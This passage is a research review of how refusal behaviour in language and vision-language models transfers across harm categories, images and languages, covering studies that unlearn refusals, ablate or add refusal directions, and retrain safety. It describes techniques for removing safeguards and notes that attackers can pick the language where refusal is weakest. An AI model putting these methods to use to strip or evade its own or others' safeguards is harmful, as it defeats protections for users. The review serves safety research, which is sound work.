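Tests of refusal show more directly whether different kinds of harm share a safeguard. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to stop refusing requests in one category, then measured refusals in seven categories. They mainly used a form of unlearning that made the model's own refusals less likely without training it on harmful answers. They targeted either cybersecurity or a category they call "safety", which they compiled from four general benchmarks of harmful requests.

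The table gives the share of requests refused.

| Category tested | Mistral: original | Mistral: cybersecurity targeted | Mistral: safety targeted | Qwen: original | Qwen: cybersecurity targeted | Qwen: safety targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 93.0% | 10.0% | 13.0% |
| Safety | 94.0% | 64.0% | 36.6% | 98.0% | 91.0% | 18.3% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% | 100% | 94.5% | 62.0% |
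| Toxicity | 100% | 99.0% | 96.5% | 100% | 100% | 71.0% |
| Medical and legal | 45.8% | 39.6% | 16.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% | 33.3% |
| Privacy | 28.0% | 28.0% | 9.5% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 25.0% |
| Sensitive content | 22.8% | 23.7% | 16.7% | 35.0% | 24.6% | 7.0% |

When the researchers targeted cybersecurity, most of the damage was confined to that category. The transfer ratio to safety, calculated from refusal rates instead of violation rates, was 0.49 in Mistral and 0.08 in Qwen, and no other category exceeded 0.13. Targeting safety had a much broader effect. The ratio to cybersecurity was about 1 in both models, and the ratio to bias was 0.99 in Mistral and 0.48 in Qwen.

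A single refusal mechanism would not, by itself, predict such a difference between the two directions of transfer. Fine-tuning on the safety category may have weakened refusal more generally because its requests came from several benchmarks. The cybersecurity requests came from one benchmark, so the models may have learned an exception for that type of prompt. Training strength may also contribute to the difference in Qwen, where the researchers updated the whole model for safety but used adapters for cybersecurity. In Mistral, they used adapters for both.

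These figures do not show how many of the new answers were harmful. After the safety training, Qwen also refused only 10.5% of harmless requests, down from 51.5%. Part of the apparent spread between categories was therefore a general shift in its threshold for refusing. In categories such as privacy, where the models already answered most requests, refusal rates could not fall much further.

Adding refusals from the other categories to the training data limited how far the loss of refusals spread. One version of Mistral refused only 27.7% of safety requests but still refused 96.0% of bias requests and 99.0% of cybersecurity requests. A model can therefore lose refusals in one category and mostly keep them in others, at least when it is trained to do so. Refusals in the other categories recovered less in Qwen and when unlearning was used.

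*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) also suggests that fine-tuning on broad harmful data can weaken refusals across harm categories. On all three tests, fine-tuning a coding model on general harmful requests weakened its refusal of harmful coding requests more than fine-tuning on harmful coding data did.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) argues that models use a common mechanism to write different types of harmful answers. After benign fine-tuning, pruned versions of three models had harmfulness scores 32% to 88% lower than unpruned ones. If this is right, harmful behavior could spread from one category to another even if each has its own refusal mechanism.

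### When harmless data removes refusal

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also affect harm categories unevenly. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that benign fine-tuning of WildGuard, a model that screens content for harm, raised its failure rate in 14 of 22 categories. The rate rose by 30 percentage points for malware and hacking, but barely changed in categories where the model had originally made no errors, such as chemical and biological harm. The paper suggests that safety erodes more where the model's original decisions were closer to the threshold. If so, the same shift could noticeably raise failures in one category but not another, even if both used the same mechanism.

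Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, studied when harmless data weakens refusal of harmful requests. They argue that the effect depends mainly on how training changes the model's behaviour. If the training data contain an answer to a harmless request that the model would refuse, training moves it from refusal to compliance, as harmful fine-tuning does.

A controlled comparison on Llama-3.1-8B used ordinary requests, altered so that the model often refused them, and kept the original harmless answers. The alteration was either in a fixed place or in varying places. When the added content was the same, the model refused almost the same share of requests with either placement before training, but the results after training were very different.

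| Training data | Harmless training requests refused before training | Harmful requests not refused after training |
|---|---|---|
| Large alteration, fixed place | 94% | 5% |
| Large alteration, varying place | 91% | 69% |
| Small alteration, varying place | 33% | 11% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the damage spreads to other refusals only when the shift from refusal to compliance is large and the model has no surface shortcut for fitting the training data without changing how it refuses. When the alteration was always in the same place, the model could learn to ignore it there and leave its other refusals intact. Across the nine conditions, the initial refusal rate alone hardly predicted the damage. They trained the model once per condition, so small differences between conditions mean little, but the gap between 5% and 69% is large.

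A model that stops refusing does not necessarily give a harmful answer. On a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help), three models trained on harmless data meant to satisfy both conditions scored 2.1 to 2.8 on one set of harmful requests. The same models scored 1.0 to 1.1 after training on ordinary harmless data and 4.6 to 4.7 after training on harmful data.

One of these models refused 3.5% of ordinary harmless requests, compared with 3.0% before. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the change was specific to safety. But the model refused so few of these requests to begin with that the test could hardly have detected a drop in its tendency to refuse. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would have been more informative.

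These results fit the idea that training on harmful data affects languages more evenly because it directly teaches the model not to refuse. They may also explain why the damage from cybersecurity training stayed mostly within that category. Requests from a single benchmark may share a recognisable style that the model learns to use as a shortcut. This remains a hypothesis because Wang and colleagues have no general way to measure in advance whether a dataset contains such a shortcut. Repeating the cybersecurity experiment with requests from several benchmarks would test it.

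## Safety training and unlearning in one form and testing in another

Harmful requests are easiest to collect as English text, so developers would like refusal training on that text to carry over to pictures, to other languages such as Slovenian, and to kinds of harm missing from the training data. Several studies have measured how well it carries over.

### Text-only unlearning

In an encouraging early result, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (*Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?*, 2024) used text alone to unlearn harmful answers in two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. They trained only the backbone, and violation rates afterwards were below 8% on text and on two tests with images.

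Their training minimises a loss with three parts:

$$L = -\eta_1\,\ell(x_h, y_h) \;+\; \eta_2\,\ell(x_h, y_r) \;+\; \eta_3\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{original}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}};\, x_n\bigr)$$

Here ℓ(x, y) measures how unlikely the model is to give answer y to request x. The first part makes harmful answers y_h to harmful requests x_h less likely. The second makes a fixed refusal y_r to the same requests more likely. The third penalises changes in the model's word probabilities on ordinary requests x_n. Chakraborty and colleagues weighted the parts 0.5, 1 and 1.

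Suppose the model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.5, so that ℓ is 0.69. Lowering the probability to 0.01 raises ℓ to 4.61 and cuts the total loss by about 2. Lowering it again to 0.0001 cuts the loss by another 2.3, although the answer was already rare. Training can therefore always reduce the first part further by making the answer rarer, and the third part has to keep this from damaging the model. In the text-only version, the ordinary requests are also text, so nothing directly preserves the model's behaviour on images.

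The second part is ordinary refusal training, so a low violation rate does not show that the model has lost any harmful knowledge.

The table gives violation rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B according to a safety classifier. Jailbreak in Pieces and JailBreakV are tests that combine images with text.

| Training | Text requests | Jailbreak in Pieces | JailBreakV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 75.7% | 37.5% |
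| Unlearning, text only | 6.0% | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Unlearning, pictures of written requests | 11.1% | 28.5% | 21.0% |
| Fine-tuning, pictures of written requests | 15.1% | 61.1% | 38.2% |
| Fine-tuning, varied images | 9.8% | 7.9% | 6.8% |

Text unlearning worked better than unlearning with images and took 2.2 hours instead of 14.7. But the image data covered only one style of harmful request, and Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the weaker result of image unlearning to this poor coverage. With more varied images, even plain fine-tuning nearly matched text unlearning on Jailbreak in Pieces, so the comparison is weak evidence that text is a better form to train on.

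The transfer ratio is not informative here. Violations fell by 10 percentage points on text and 68 on Jailbreak in Pieces, and the resulting ratio of 6.7 is high mainly because text violations had little room to fall.

### Unlearning in both directions

In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, InstructBLIP-7B and IDEFICS-9B to unlearn from text and tested them on images, then did the reverse with the same loss. All three models date from 2023, so the results may not hold for current models, especially native multimodal ones.

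After text unlearning, the classifier flagged fewer than 0.5% of each model's answers to 500 image requests. These images were pictures of written requests, so the test shows that the safeguard worked on text the model read from an image. It does not show whether the model would refuse when the harmful content was in a photograph of an object or scene. Changing how the text appeared in the images also brought back much of the suppressed behaviour.

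Image unlearning carried over to text less completely. The table gives the classifier's count of harmful answers and the share of answers without a stock refusal phrase. Each transfer ratio, calculated from the paper's figures, is the fall in one of these measures on text divided by its fall on images.

| Model | Text, classifier | Text, no refusal phrase | Ratio, classifier | Ratio, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
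| LLaVA-1.5 | 36.1% → 13.9% | 73.6% → 40.3% | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| InstructBLIP | 15.3% → 2.8% | 95.2% → 3.1% | 0.49 | 1.03 |
| IDEFICS | 31.9% → 9.7% | 100% → 31.9% | 1.08 | 0.89 |

The text test had only 72 requests, six on each of 12 harmful topics. The classifier's figures after unlearning correspond to ten harmful answers from LLaVA, two from InstructBLIP and seven from IDEFICS.

For LLaVA, the two measures give 13.9% (10 answers) and 40.3% (29 answers). Balaji and colleagues explain that the unlearned model often produced repetitive or incoherent text, which contains no refusal phrase but helps no one. Some of the requests also have harmless answers. One asks about materials for controlled demolition in mining, and phrase matching counts a proper answer as a failure.

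The classifier has the opposite fault and misses many unsafe answers. Three people labelled a sample of answers from across the safety tests. The classifier missed 49% of the answers they considered unsafe, and 74% of those from unlearned models. It therefore caught more than half of the unsafe answers before unlearning but only about a quarter afterwards, so a model whose behaviour had not changed would seem to have halved its violations. LLaVA's measured violation rate fell by 61%, from 36.1% to 13.9%. The human labels confirm that unlearning had a large real effect, lowering the violation rate in their sample by 36 points, but they do not show how large the effect was on LLaVA's answers to text.

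### How fusion design might affect transfer

Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how each combines images with text. LLaVA places the projector's output next to the text. InstructBLIP first compresses the image into 32 vectors. IDEFICS feeds image information into the backbone through extra layers at many depths. In their account, the last two designs tie images and text closely, so unlearning in one affects the other, while LLaVA's looser design lets the backbone develop separate ways of handling each.

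Text unlearning in LLaVA reduced the share of image requests that the model did not refuse from 86% to 1%, even though separate handling of text and images should limit transfer in both directions. Balaji and colleagues suggest that the change happened at the point where the model settles on an answer. Its internal states on harmful images hardly changed during text unlearning, scoring 0.95 on a similarity scale where 1 means no change. If so, the transfer came through a decision to refuse that text and image requests share.

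The ranking of the designs is also uncertain. Transfer is most complete in InstructBLIP when measured by phrase matching, but in IDEFICS when measured by the classifier. IDEFICS's accuracy on ordinary image questions fell from 23.7% to 11.5%, so general damage may account for some of its apparent transfer. The models also differ in other ways. InstructBLIP's developers kept its backbone frozen when they added vision, so the backbone could not learn a separate response to images.

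The gap between the two directions may come from the tests rather than the models, because the text test may have been harder. It mixed direct requests with academic questions, fictional scenarios and unfinished sentences, while the image test used only one style of pictured text.

Training the encoder or fusion parts without the backbone had no effect on responses to text requests. In LLaVA this was inevitable, because text never passes through those parts.

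### Choosing which parts to train

To improve transfer, Balaji and colleagues restricted unlearning to the parts of the model that matter most to both modalities. They divided the model into blocks, each consisting of one component in one layer. They then took 100 harmful examples from the modality they were training on and 50 from the other, and calculated a score for each block b:

$$S_b = \sum_{i,j}\left|\,g_{b,i}^{\text{other}}\;C_b^{-1}\;\bigl(g_{b,j}^{\text{train}}\bigr)^{\top}\right|$$

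Here g summarises how strongly an example would change the block during training, i and j index the two sets of examples, and C corrects for blocks that change a lot on any training example. A high score means the block responds strongly to harmful examples in both modalities. The formula ignores signs, so it does not predict whether training the block will make the model safer.

The researchers trained the highest-scoring blocks and froze the others. Scoring added less than 9% to the training time. In LLaVA, training half the blocks on images cut harmful answers to text from ten (13.9%) to one (1.4%). In the other two models, training 30% of the blocks cut harmful answers to zero. IDEFICS also answered ordinary image questions more accurately after unlearning.

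Phrase matching does not show the same improvement. The share of LLaVA's answers without a refusal phrase rose from 40.3% to 43.1%, and InstructBLIP's rose from 3.1% to 5.9%. An increase in incoherent answers could explain this, but so could harmful answers that the classifier missed. The researchers also compared several shares of blocks and chose the best for each model, which favours the method. With 30% of the blocks, LLaVA's figure was 5.6%.

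The method still needs harmful examples in the other modality, but only a few dozen, and it uses them to choose blocks rather than to train the model.

### When the question gives the picture away

An image test can exaggerate transfer if the accompanying question already reveals the harm. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this visual safety information leakage.

Imagine that developers train a recipe assistant, using only text, to decline recipes that contain nuts. They show it a photograph of a cake and ask, "How do I bake this walnut cake?" It declines, but it would have declined without the photograph. If they ask, "How do I bake this?", only the photograph shows the walnuts. Suppose the assistant declines 98% of questions that name nuts but only 20% of those where nuts appear only in the photograph. On a test in which 95 of 100 questions name nuts, it would decline about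 94% overall, and the developers might conclude that their text training had carried over to images.

Hu and colleagues define leakage using a judge J that labels a question T and an image I as safe or unsafe. A pair leaks if

$$J(T, I) = J(T) = \text{unsafe}$$

In four widely used tests, including JailBreakV, a judge model labelled only 31% to 91% of the image-text pairs unsafe. At least 97% of those pairs also counted as unsafe without the image. The judge may have missed pairs where the harm was in the image, which would make leakage look more common than it is.

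Leakage could explain much of the drop that Chakraborty and colleagues found on JailBreakV. It is a less convincing explanation for Jailbreak in Pieces, which was not among the four tests and pairs harmful images with text that can be harmless on its own.

Text-only unlearning may also damage the model. When Hu and colleagues repeated it on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model gave safe responses in 90% to 100% of cases on the leaky tests, but only because it had become useless. It kept repeating itself, and so scored zero on two tests of general ability. Chakraborty and colleagues had found no loss of accuracy on image questions, but their questions needed only a word or a phrase in reply, which might hide a tendency to repeat. It is unclear why the two results differ. This kind of failure is possible because the first part of the loss has no limit, especially when the third part covers only text.

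Ordinary text fine-tuning did not have this problem. It raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of safe responses on JailBreakV from 51% to 96%, compared with 82% for fine-tuning on images and text. Hu and colleagues then built VLSBench, a test of 2,241 question-image pairs in which the question sounds harmless and the harm becomes clear only with the image. The table shows the share of safe responses on this test.

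| Model | Before | After text fine-tuning | After image-and-text fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.6% | 14.0% | 21.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 8.7% | 14.7% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13.8% | 67.4% | 78.4% |

Training with images worked better in all three models, as Hu and colleagues concluded. But text training achieved 83% of the gain from training with images in Qwen2-VL, compared with 50% and 31% in the two LLaVA models. Leakage does not explain the Qwen2-VL result. Perhaps Qwen2-VL could already recognise many harmful combinations and needed only to learn to act on that recognition, whereas the LLaVA models could not recognise them.

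A general increase in caution could also explain these results. Most of Qwen2-VL's safe responses after text training were warnings rather than refusals, and VLSBench contains no harmless pairs to test whether the model had begun to warn about everything.

### Safety training in English

The same problem arises with languages, some of which have very little safety data. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) retrained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters from which other developers had removed refusal by ablation. They used direct preference optimisation on pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer, either in English alone or in 12 European languages. They tested each model on 1,400 harmful requests per language.

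The table gives violation rates for the 70B model. The original is Llama-3.1-70B before ablation.

| Test language | Original | Refusal removed | Retrained in English | Retrained in 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.3% | 81.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| German | 0.4% | 49.8% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Polish | 3.3% | 88.9% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Latvian | 5.6% | 57.3% | 7.5% | 1.1% |
| Slovak | 2.4% | 72.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
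| Slovenian | 7.4% | 73.3% | 19.8% | 1.5% |
| Average of all 12 | 3.0% | 67.9% | 5.1% | 0.5% |

Safety training in English removed most violations in every language, but one in five harmful requests in Slovenian still got a harmful answer. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English is not enough.

Results from the smaller model do not support that conclusion. Its average violation rate was 2.5% after training in English alone, slightly lower than the 3.5% after training in all 12 languages, even though the multilingual set had 12 times as many examples. In separate runs on single languages, training in English gave the lowest violation rates across languages, while training in Latvian and Lithuanian gave the highest. Related languages, such as Polish and Czech, gave similar results. Safety training in English can therefore carry over well to other languages, but not reliably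 enough for developers to skip testing them.

The training pairs always preferred refusal, so some of the improvement may come from refusing more requests of every kind.

Other experiments also found wide but uneven protection. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), training only on high-resource languages, those with plenty of text available, left Gemma-2-9B with a violation rate of 1.16% on a multilingual test. Qwen3-8B's rate was 5.88% on the same test and 23.39% on another. How well such training appears to work can therefore depend on the model and the test questions.

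Adding languages to the training data does not guarantee protection either. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested several standard methods on Qwen3-8B, using harmful requests in several languages. After supervised fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 96% of requests in one low-resource language, compared with an average of 17% over ten languages.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that multilingual safety training improved safety in languages missing from the training data almost as much as in those it included. Over-refusal rose only slightly in the Apertus model but substantially in Olmo. Further preference training on the models' own answers removed the increase in Apertus but left part of it in some other models.

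*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, concludes that standard safety training methods transfer the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests more easily than the language skill needed to apply it. Supervised fine-tuning made refusals more common and more fluent, while preference optimisation made them more precise but no more fluent. No version of the model was safe, helpful and fluent at once.

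### Unlearning facts across languages

Unlearning a particular fact seems to leave more gaps than training a general habit of refusal. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) taught models facts, such as details about invented authors, in one language, made the models unlearn them in the same language, and tested what remained in 173 other combinations of language and script.

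They measured remaining access as

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{unlearned}} - p_{\text{never taught}}}{p_{\text{taught}} - p_{\text{never taught}}}$$

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If it is 0.85 after teaching, 0.25 after unlearning and 0.05 in a model that never saw the fact, R is 0.25, so unlearning has removed 75% of the access. For a fair comparison, the researchers stopped each method once it had removed about 95% of the access in the training language.

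The table gives averages for three unlearning methods.

| Method | Removed in training language | Removed with question and answer in another language | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97% | 82% | 30% | 49% |
| GradDiff | 100% | 111% | 71% | 26% |
| RMU | 100% | 64% | 18% | 75% |

With RMU, fewer than one language in five reached 90% removal. GradDiff's effect spread further across languages, but its average removal was above 100%, meaning it made correct answers less likely than in a model that had never learned the facts. This suggests it suppressed more than the facts themselves. The worst cases were mostly low-resource languages, but Russian and Chinese were also consistently difficult.

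Unlearning can fail even within one language, because it may suppress the answer to a question in one script but leave it largely intact in another. After Skow and colleagues used Hindi questions in Roman letters to unlearn one fact, the probability of the correct answer to such a question fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. For the same question in the usual Hindi script, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

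Unlearning in every language takes a lot of resources, and in these experiments it did more damage to facts the model should have kept. Skow and colleagues therefore developed a way to choose a few training languages whose internal representations resemble those of many others. Compared with choosing a set of languages uniformly at random, this reduced the average remaining access to the unlearned information in the other languages by 8% to 27%. Combining the languages that worked best individually did not reliably give a good set.

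*Multilingual Amnesia* (2026), which studied the unlearning of facts and stereotypes, reports that the effects mostly stayed in the language used for unlearning, with partial transfer between similar languages such as English and French. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that transfer also depends on script and on each language's share of the original training data. It also found that the knowledge could be restored across languages, so unlearning had suppressed it without fully erasing it.

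These results show that a model can pass every test in the language and wording of its training and still fail when either changes. They do not directly predict how refusal carries over, because a model can learn to refuse harmful requests as a class, whereas each fact needs its own change.

### Safety training on one kind of harm

Refusal can also spread from one kind of harm to another. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started from a version of Mistral-7B that followed instructions but had no safety training. This model gave harmful answers to 92% of harmful requests.

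Copies of the model were fine-tuned on 500 ordinary requests and 500 harmful ones with safe answers. The harmful requests came either from many categories or from only one, which was harassment or illegal activity. Another model wrote the safe answers by revising harmful ones according to one of four sets of principles. Three sets represented ethical traditions based on consequences, duties or virtues, and the fourth required the AI to serve human authority.

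The researchers used requests about chemical and biological harm to test the models trained on harassment, and requests for misinformation to test the models trained on illegal activity. They had used two other models to screen the training data and remove any examples from the test category. Without this training, the model's violation rates were 97.6% for chemical and biological harm and 90.7% for misinformation.

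| Principles | Chemical and biological: trained on harassment | Chemical and biological: trained broadly | Misinformation: trained on illegal activity | Misinformation: trained broadly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtues | 44.3% | 8.6% | 13.3% | 4.1% |
| Duties | 36.7% | 7.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |
| Consequences | 31.9% | 13.8% | 24.4% | 5.2% |
| Human authority | 44.3% | 10.5% | 28.9% | 24.1% |

The transfer ratio was 0.63 to 0.79 from harassment to chemical and biological harm, and 0.78 to 0.91 from illegal activity to misinformation. The effects of narrow training therefore spread widely, but a model that still answers a third or more of requests about chemical and biological harm is not safe in that category.

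The training category mattered a great deal. Models trained on illegal activity gave harmful answers to only 5% to 14% of chemical and biological requests, about as few as the broadly trained models. Illegal activity is a wide category, and the researchers screened those examples only for misinformation, so some may have overlapped with chemical and biological harm. Breadth also seems to matter when removing safeguards, since Mushtaq and colleagues found that targeting refusals from several benchmarks affected other categories more than targeting cybersecurity refusals did.

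Training also changed the models' stated views on ethics. After training on harassment with duty-based answers, a model agreed with 96% of statements typical of duty-based ethics, up from 63%. Training with answers based on consequences raised agreement with utilitarian statements from 61% to 84%. Del Pinal and colleagues argue that narrow training brings out a whole character that the model learned to imitate from its original data. This would be the counterpart of emergent misalignment, and it means the spread from one category to others need not come from a refusal mechanism alone.

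The study used one small model and did not report how often the trained models refused harmless requests. The 500 ordinary examples should have limited over-refusal, but at least one version, the broad model trained to serve human authority, often avoided taking a position on the ethical statements.

### Comparing safety training with removal

Krasnodębska and colleagues measured violations by the 70B Llama model before refusal was ablated, after ablation and after retraining, so the two effects can be compared directly. Ablation raised violations by 77.9 percentage points in English and by an average of 64.3 in the six languages they class as low-resource, a transfer ratio of 0.83. Retraining in English lowered violations by 81.1 and 59.6 points, a ratio of 0.74. By this measure, the effect of retraining carried over to the low-resource languages almost as well as the effect of ablation.

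The gap was wider in some languages, such as Slovenian, where the ratios were 0.85 for removal and 0.66 for retraining. Ablation and training are different kinds of change, so the comparison shows only how two particular methods behaved in one model. The ablated model may still have recognised harmful requests in all 12 languages, in which case English training only had to restore its refusals. Teaching a model to recognise harm in a language it handles poorly would probably be harder.

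In the available experiments, narrow safety training spread more widely across kinds of harm than narrow removal did. Del Pinal and colleagues' results give ratios of 0.63 to 0.91, all higher than any ratio from Mushtaq and colleagues' removal of cybersecurity refusals. But Del Pinal and colleagues started with a model that refused almost nothing, while Mushtaq and colleagues started with models that already refused many requests. The two studies also used different training methods and harm categories.

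Balaji and colleagues found that image unlearning reduced violations on text in all three models they tested. Lee and colleagues mixed safety examples that included images into visual training, but this had little effect on text. There is no similar comparison for images, because nobody has removed refusal from these models through images alone and then tested them on text.

The results on VLSBench and across languages fit the idea that models recognise harm separately in each modality or language but share a refusal step better than the idea that their safeguards are fully separate. Training on text helped Qwen2-VL refuse many requests whose harm was visible only with the image. It helped the LLaVA models much less, and they may not have recognised the harm. Training in English restored refusal in 11 other languages.

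Even if safety and its loss spread equally well across languages and modalities, a developer has to protect all of them, while someone who wants a harmful answer can choose the one in which the model refuses least. A 20% violation rate in Slovenian is therefore a serious gap, even when the average over 12 languages is 5%.

Safety training can also worsen answers to harmless requests in languages where it gives little protection. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without safety training in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. A judge model compared their answers to harmless requests that sounded dangerous. It preferred the model without safety training more often in most of the other languages than in English, and safety training also gave less protection in many of those languages.

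## Steering models with a refusal direction taken from one language, harm type or modality

Steering is a more targeted test of transfer than fine-tuning or unlearning. Researchers calculate a refusal direction from one kind of input, such as English text, then add or remove it while the model processes another kind, such as Thai text or a photograph. If refusals change, the model uses at least part of the same mechanism to refuse both kinds of input.

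### Adding and removing a direction

Researchers remove a direction by deleting the part of the model's internal state that lies along it. For example, if the state is (3, 2) and the refusal direction runs along the first number, removal leaves (0, 2). If removing the direction makes the model answer Thai requests that it used to refuse, its refusals in Thai depended on something along that direction.

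Adding the direction moves the state further along it, for example from (3, 2) to (5, 2). A rise in refusals would show that the direction can trigger refusal, but the model may normally refuse through a different mechanism.

Addition is also the weaker test because adding a direction strongly enough can make a model refuse everything. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a way to make vision-language models refuse questions on chosen subjects. When they steered the model towards refusal on every question, it refused 95% of questions on banned subjects, but also 97% of those on permitted subjects. Without steering, it had refused none of the permitted questions. A rise in refusals therefore means little unless researchers also test harmless requests.

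### Directions from languages with working safeguards

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* applied both tests to text models in 14 languages. The researchers machine-translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages and calculated a refusal direction from 128 requests of each kind in one language. They gave the models 572 other harmful requests in every language and used a classifier to measure the share that the models answered. This compliance rate is an upper limit on the violation rate.

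Before any intervention, Gemma-2-9B complied with 0.4% of the harmful requests in English, 1.4% in German, 4.5% in Thai and 56.6% in Yoruba. Removing the English refusal direction greatly increased compliance across the languages in models from four families. In three models, removing a direction taken from German, Chinese or Thai instead brought compliance close to or above 90% in every language where the safeguards had worked before.

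Adding the English refusal direction had the opposite effect, reducing Gemma's compliance to zero in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

The removal results are strong evidence of a shared mechanism. If the models had separate refusal mechanisms for German and Chinese, deleting a direction calculated from German text should have left most Chinese refusals in place.

The researchers found that refusal directions were nearly parallel across languages, so this shared mechanism does not explain why safeguards are weaker in some of them. However, the models separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English, as measured by the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups are compact and far apart and near 0 when they overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.24 in German, Chinese and Thai. In the model's internal representations,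 harmful requests that it answered lay between the refused ones and the harmless ones. This fits the hypothesis that models recognise harm separately in each language but share a refusal step, which receives a weaker signal in some languages.

However, the silhouette score does not always predict safety. Yoruba scored 0.32 in Llama, well above German, yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. The researchers attribute Yoruba's higher score to its harmful requests forming a compact group, even though that group was poorly separated from the harmless one.

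### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

Yoruba was the only language in that experiment with very weak safeguards, and the researchers did not report a direction calculated from Yoruba in their main tests. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the experiment to Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia. The model, Qwen2.5-14B, originally complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

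Compliance in Bashkir and Tajik was already high, so Ivanova divided each change by the largest possible increase, as Domingues and colleagues did for emergent misalignment. Removing the English refusal direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 87.9% to 97.7%, which is 9.8 of a possible 12.1 points, or 0.81.

The table gives compliance after removing each direction, with the corrected score in brackets.

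| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.25) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

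Refusal directions transferred strongly both ways between English and Belarusian. The English direction also transferred to Bashkir, but removing the Bashkir direction hardly affected refusals in English.

Ivanova concludes that directions from languages with very weak safeguards do not reliably change refusal in any language. The table supports this better for Bashkir than for Tajik, since removing the Tajik direction almost tripled compliance in Belarusian, from 24.7% to 71.9%. The score of −1.30 for Bashkir makes a fall of 15.7 points look larger than it is, because the correction divides by a small number.

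At the layer Ivanova used, the Belarusian direction closely matched the English one, but the Bashkir direction was nearly perpendicular to it, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. Across all layers, the similarity peaked later for Bashkir, at around layers 35 to 40 instead of layer 30, and earlier for Tajik. The model may therefore carry a related signal for Bashkir in later layers, which the removal test did not use. Repeating the test with a direction from those layers would show whether that signal affects refusal.

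These results fit a shared refusal mechanism that Bashkir requests rarely activate, and they do not show that Bashkir has its own. The model refused only about one in eight harmful requests in Bashkir, which left few refusals for calculating a direction, and most of those refusals disappeared when Ivanova removed the English direction. Adding the English direction reduced compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, so the model can refuse in these languages when something triggers refusal. The silhouette score was 0.046 in Bashkir and 0.356 in English, which suggests that the model hardly distinguished harmful Bashkir requests from harmless ones.

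Poor translation could produce the same pattern by making harmful requests hard to recognise. Ivanova checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about Bashkir. The addition test covered only harmful requests, so the extra refusals may reflect a greater tendency to refuse any request, harmful or not. All the results come from one model.

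### Eleven kinds of refusal

Refusal directions vary more between kinds of refusal than between languages with working safeguards. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* calculated them for 11 sets of prompts in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Some sets concern harm, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others contain requests with missing information, requests for things a text model cannot do, questions that treat the model as a person, and harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

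In Gemma, the refusal directions from two different prompt sets typically had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Recalculating a direction from different prompts in the same set usually gave a cosine above 0.95, so the differences between sets were not just noise.

At the highest strength tested, Gemma refused at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones, whichever direction the researchers added. This is a weak comparison of the directions, because differences between them can't show up when the model refuses almost everything.

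At a lower strength, refusal of harmless prompts ranged from 47% with the direction for incomplete requests to 100% with the directions for crime and hate speech. But some directions may have a stronger effect than others at the same strength. When the strengths were set so that Gemma refused 66% of harmless prompts, it refused 100% of harmful ones with the direction for questions that treat it as a person and 98% with the direction for crime. This supports the paper's conclusion that all the directions produce the same trade-off, although refusal of harmful prompts was at least 89% at every strength, which again left little room for differences.

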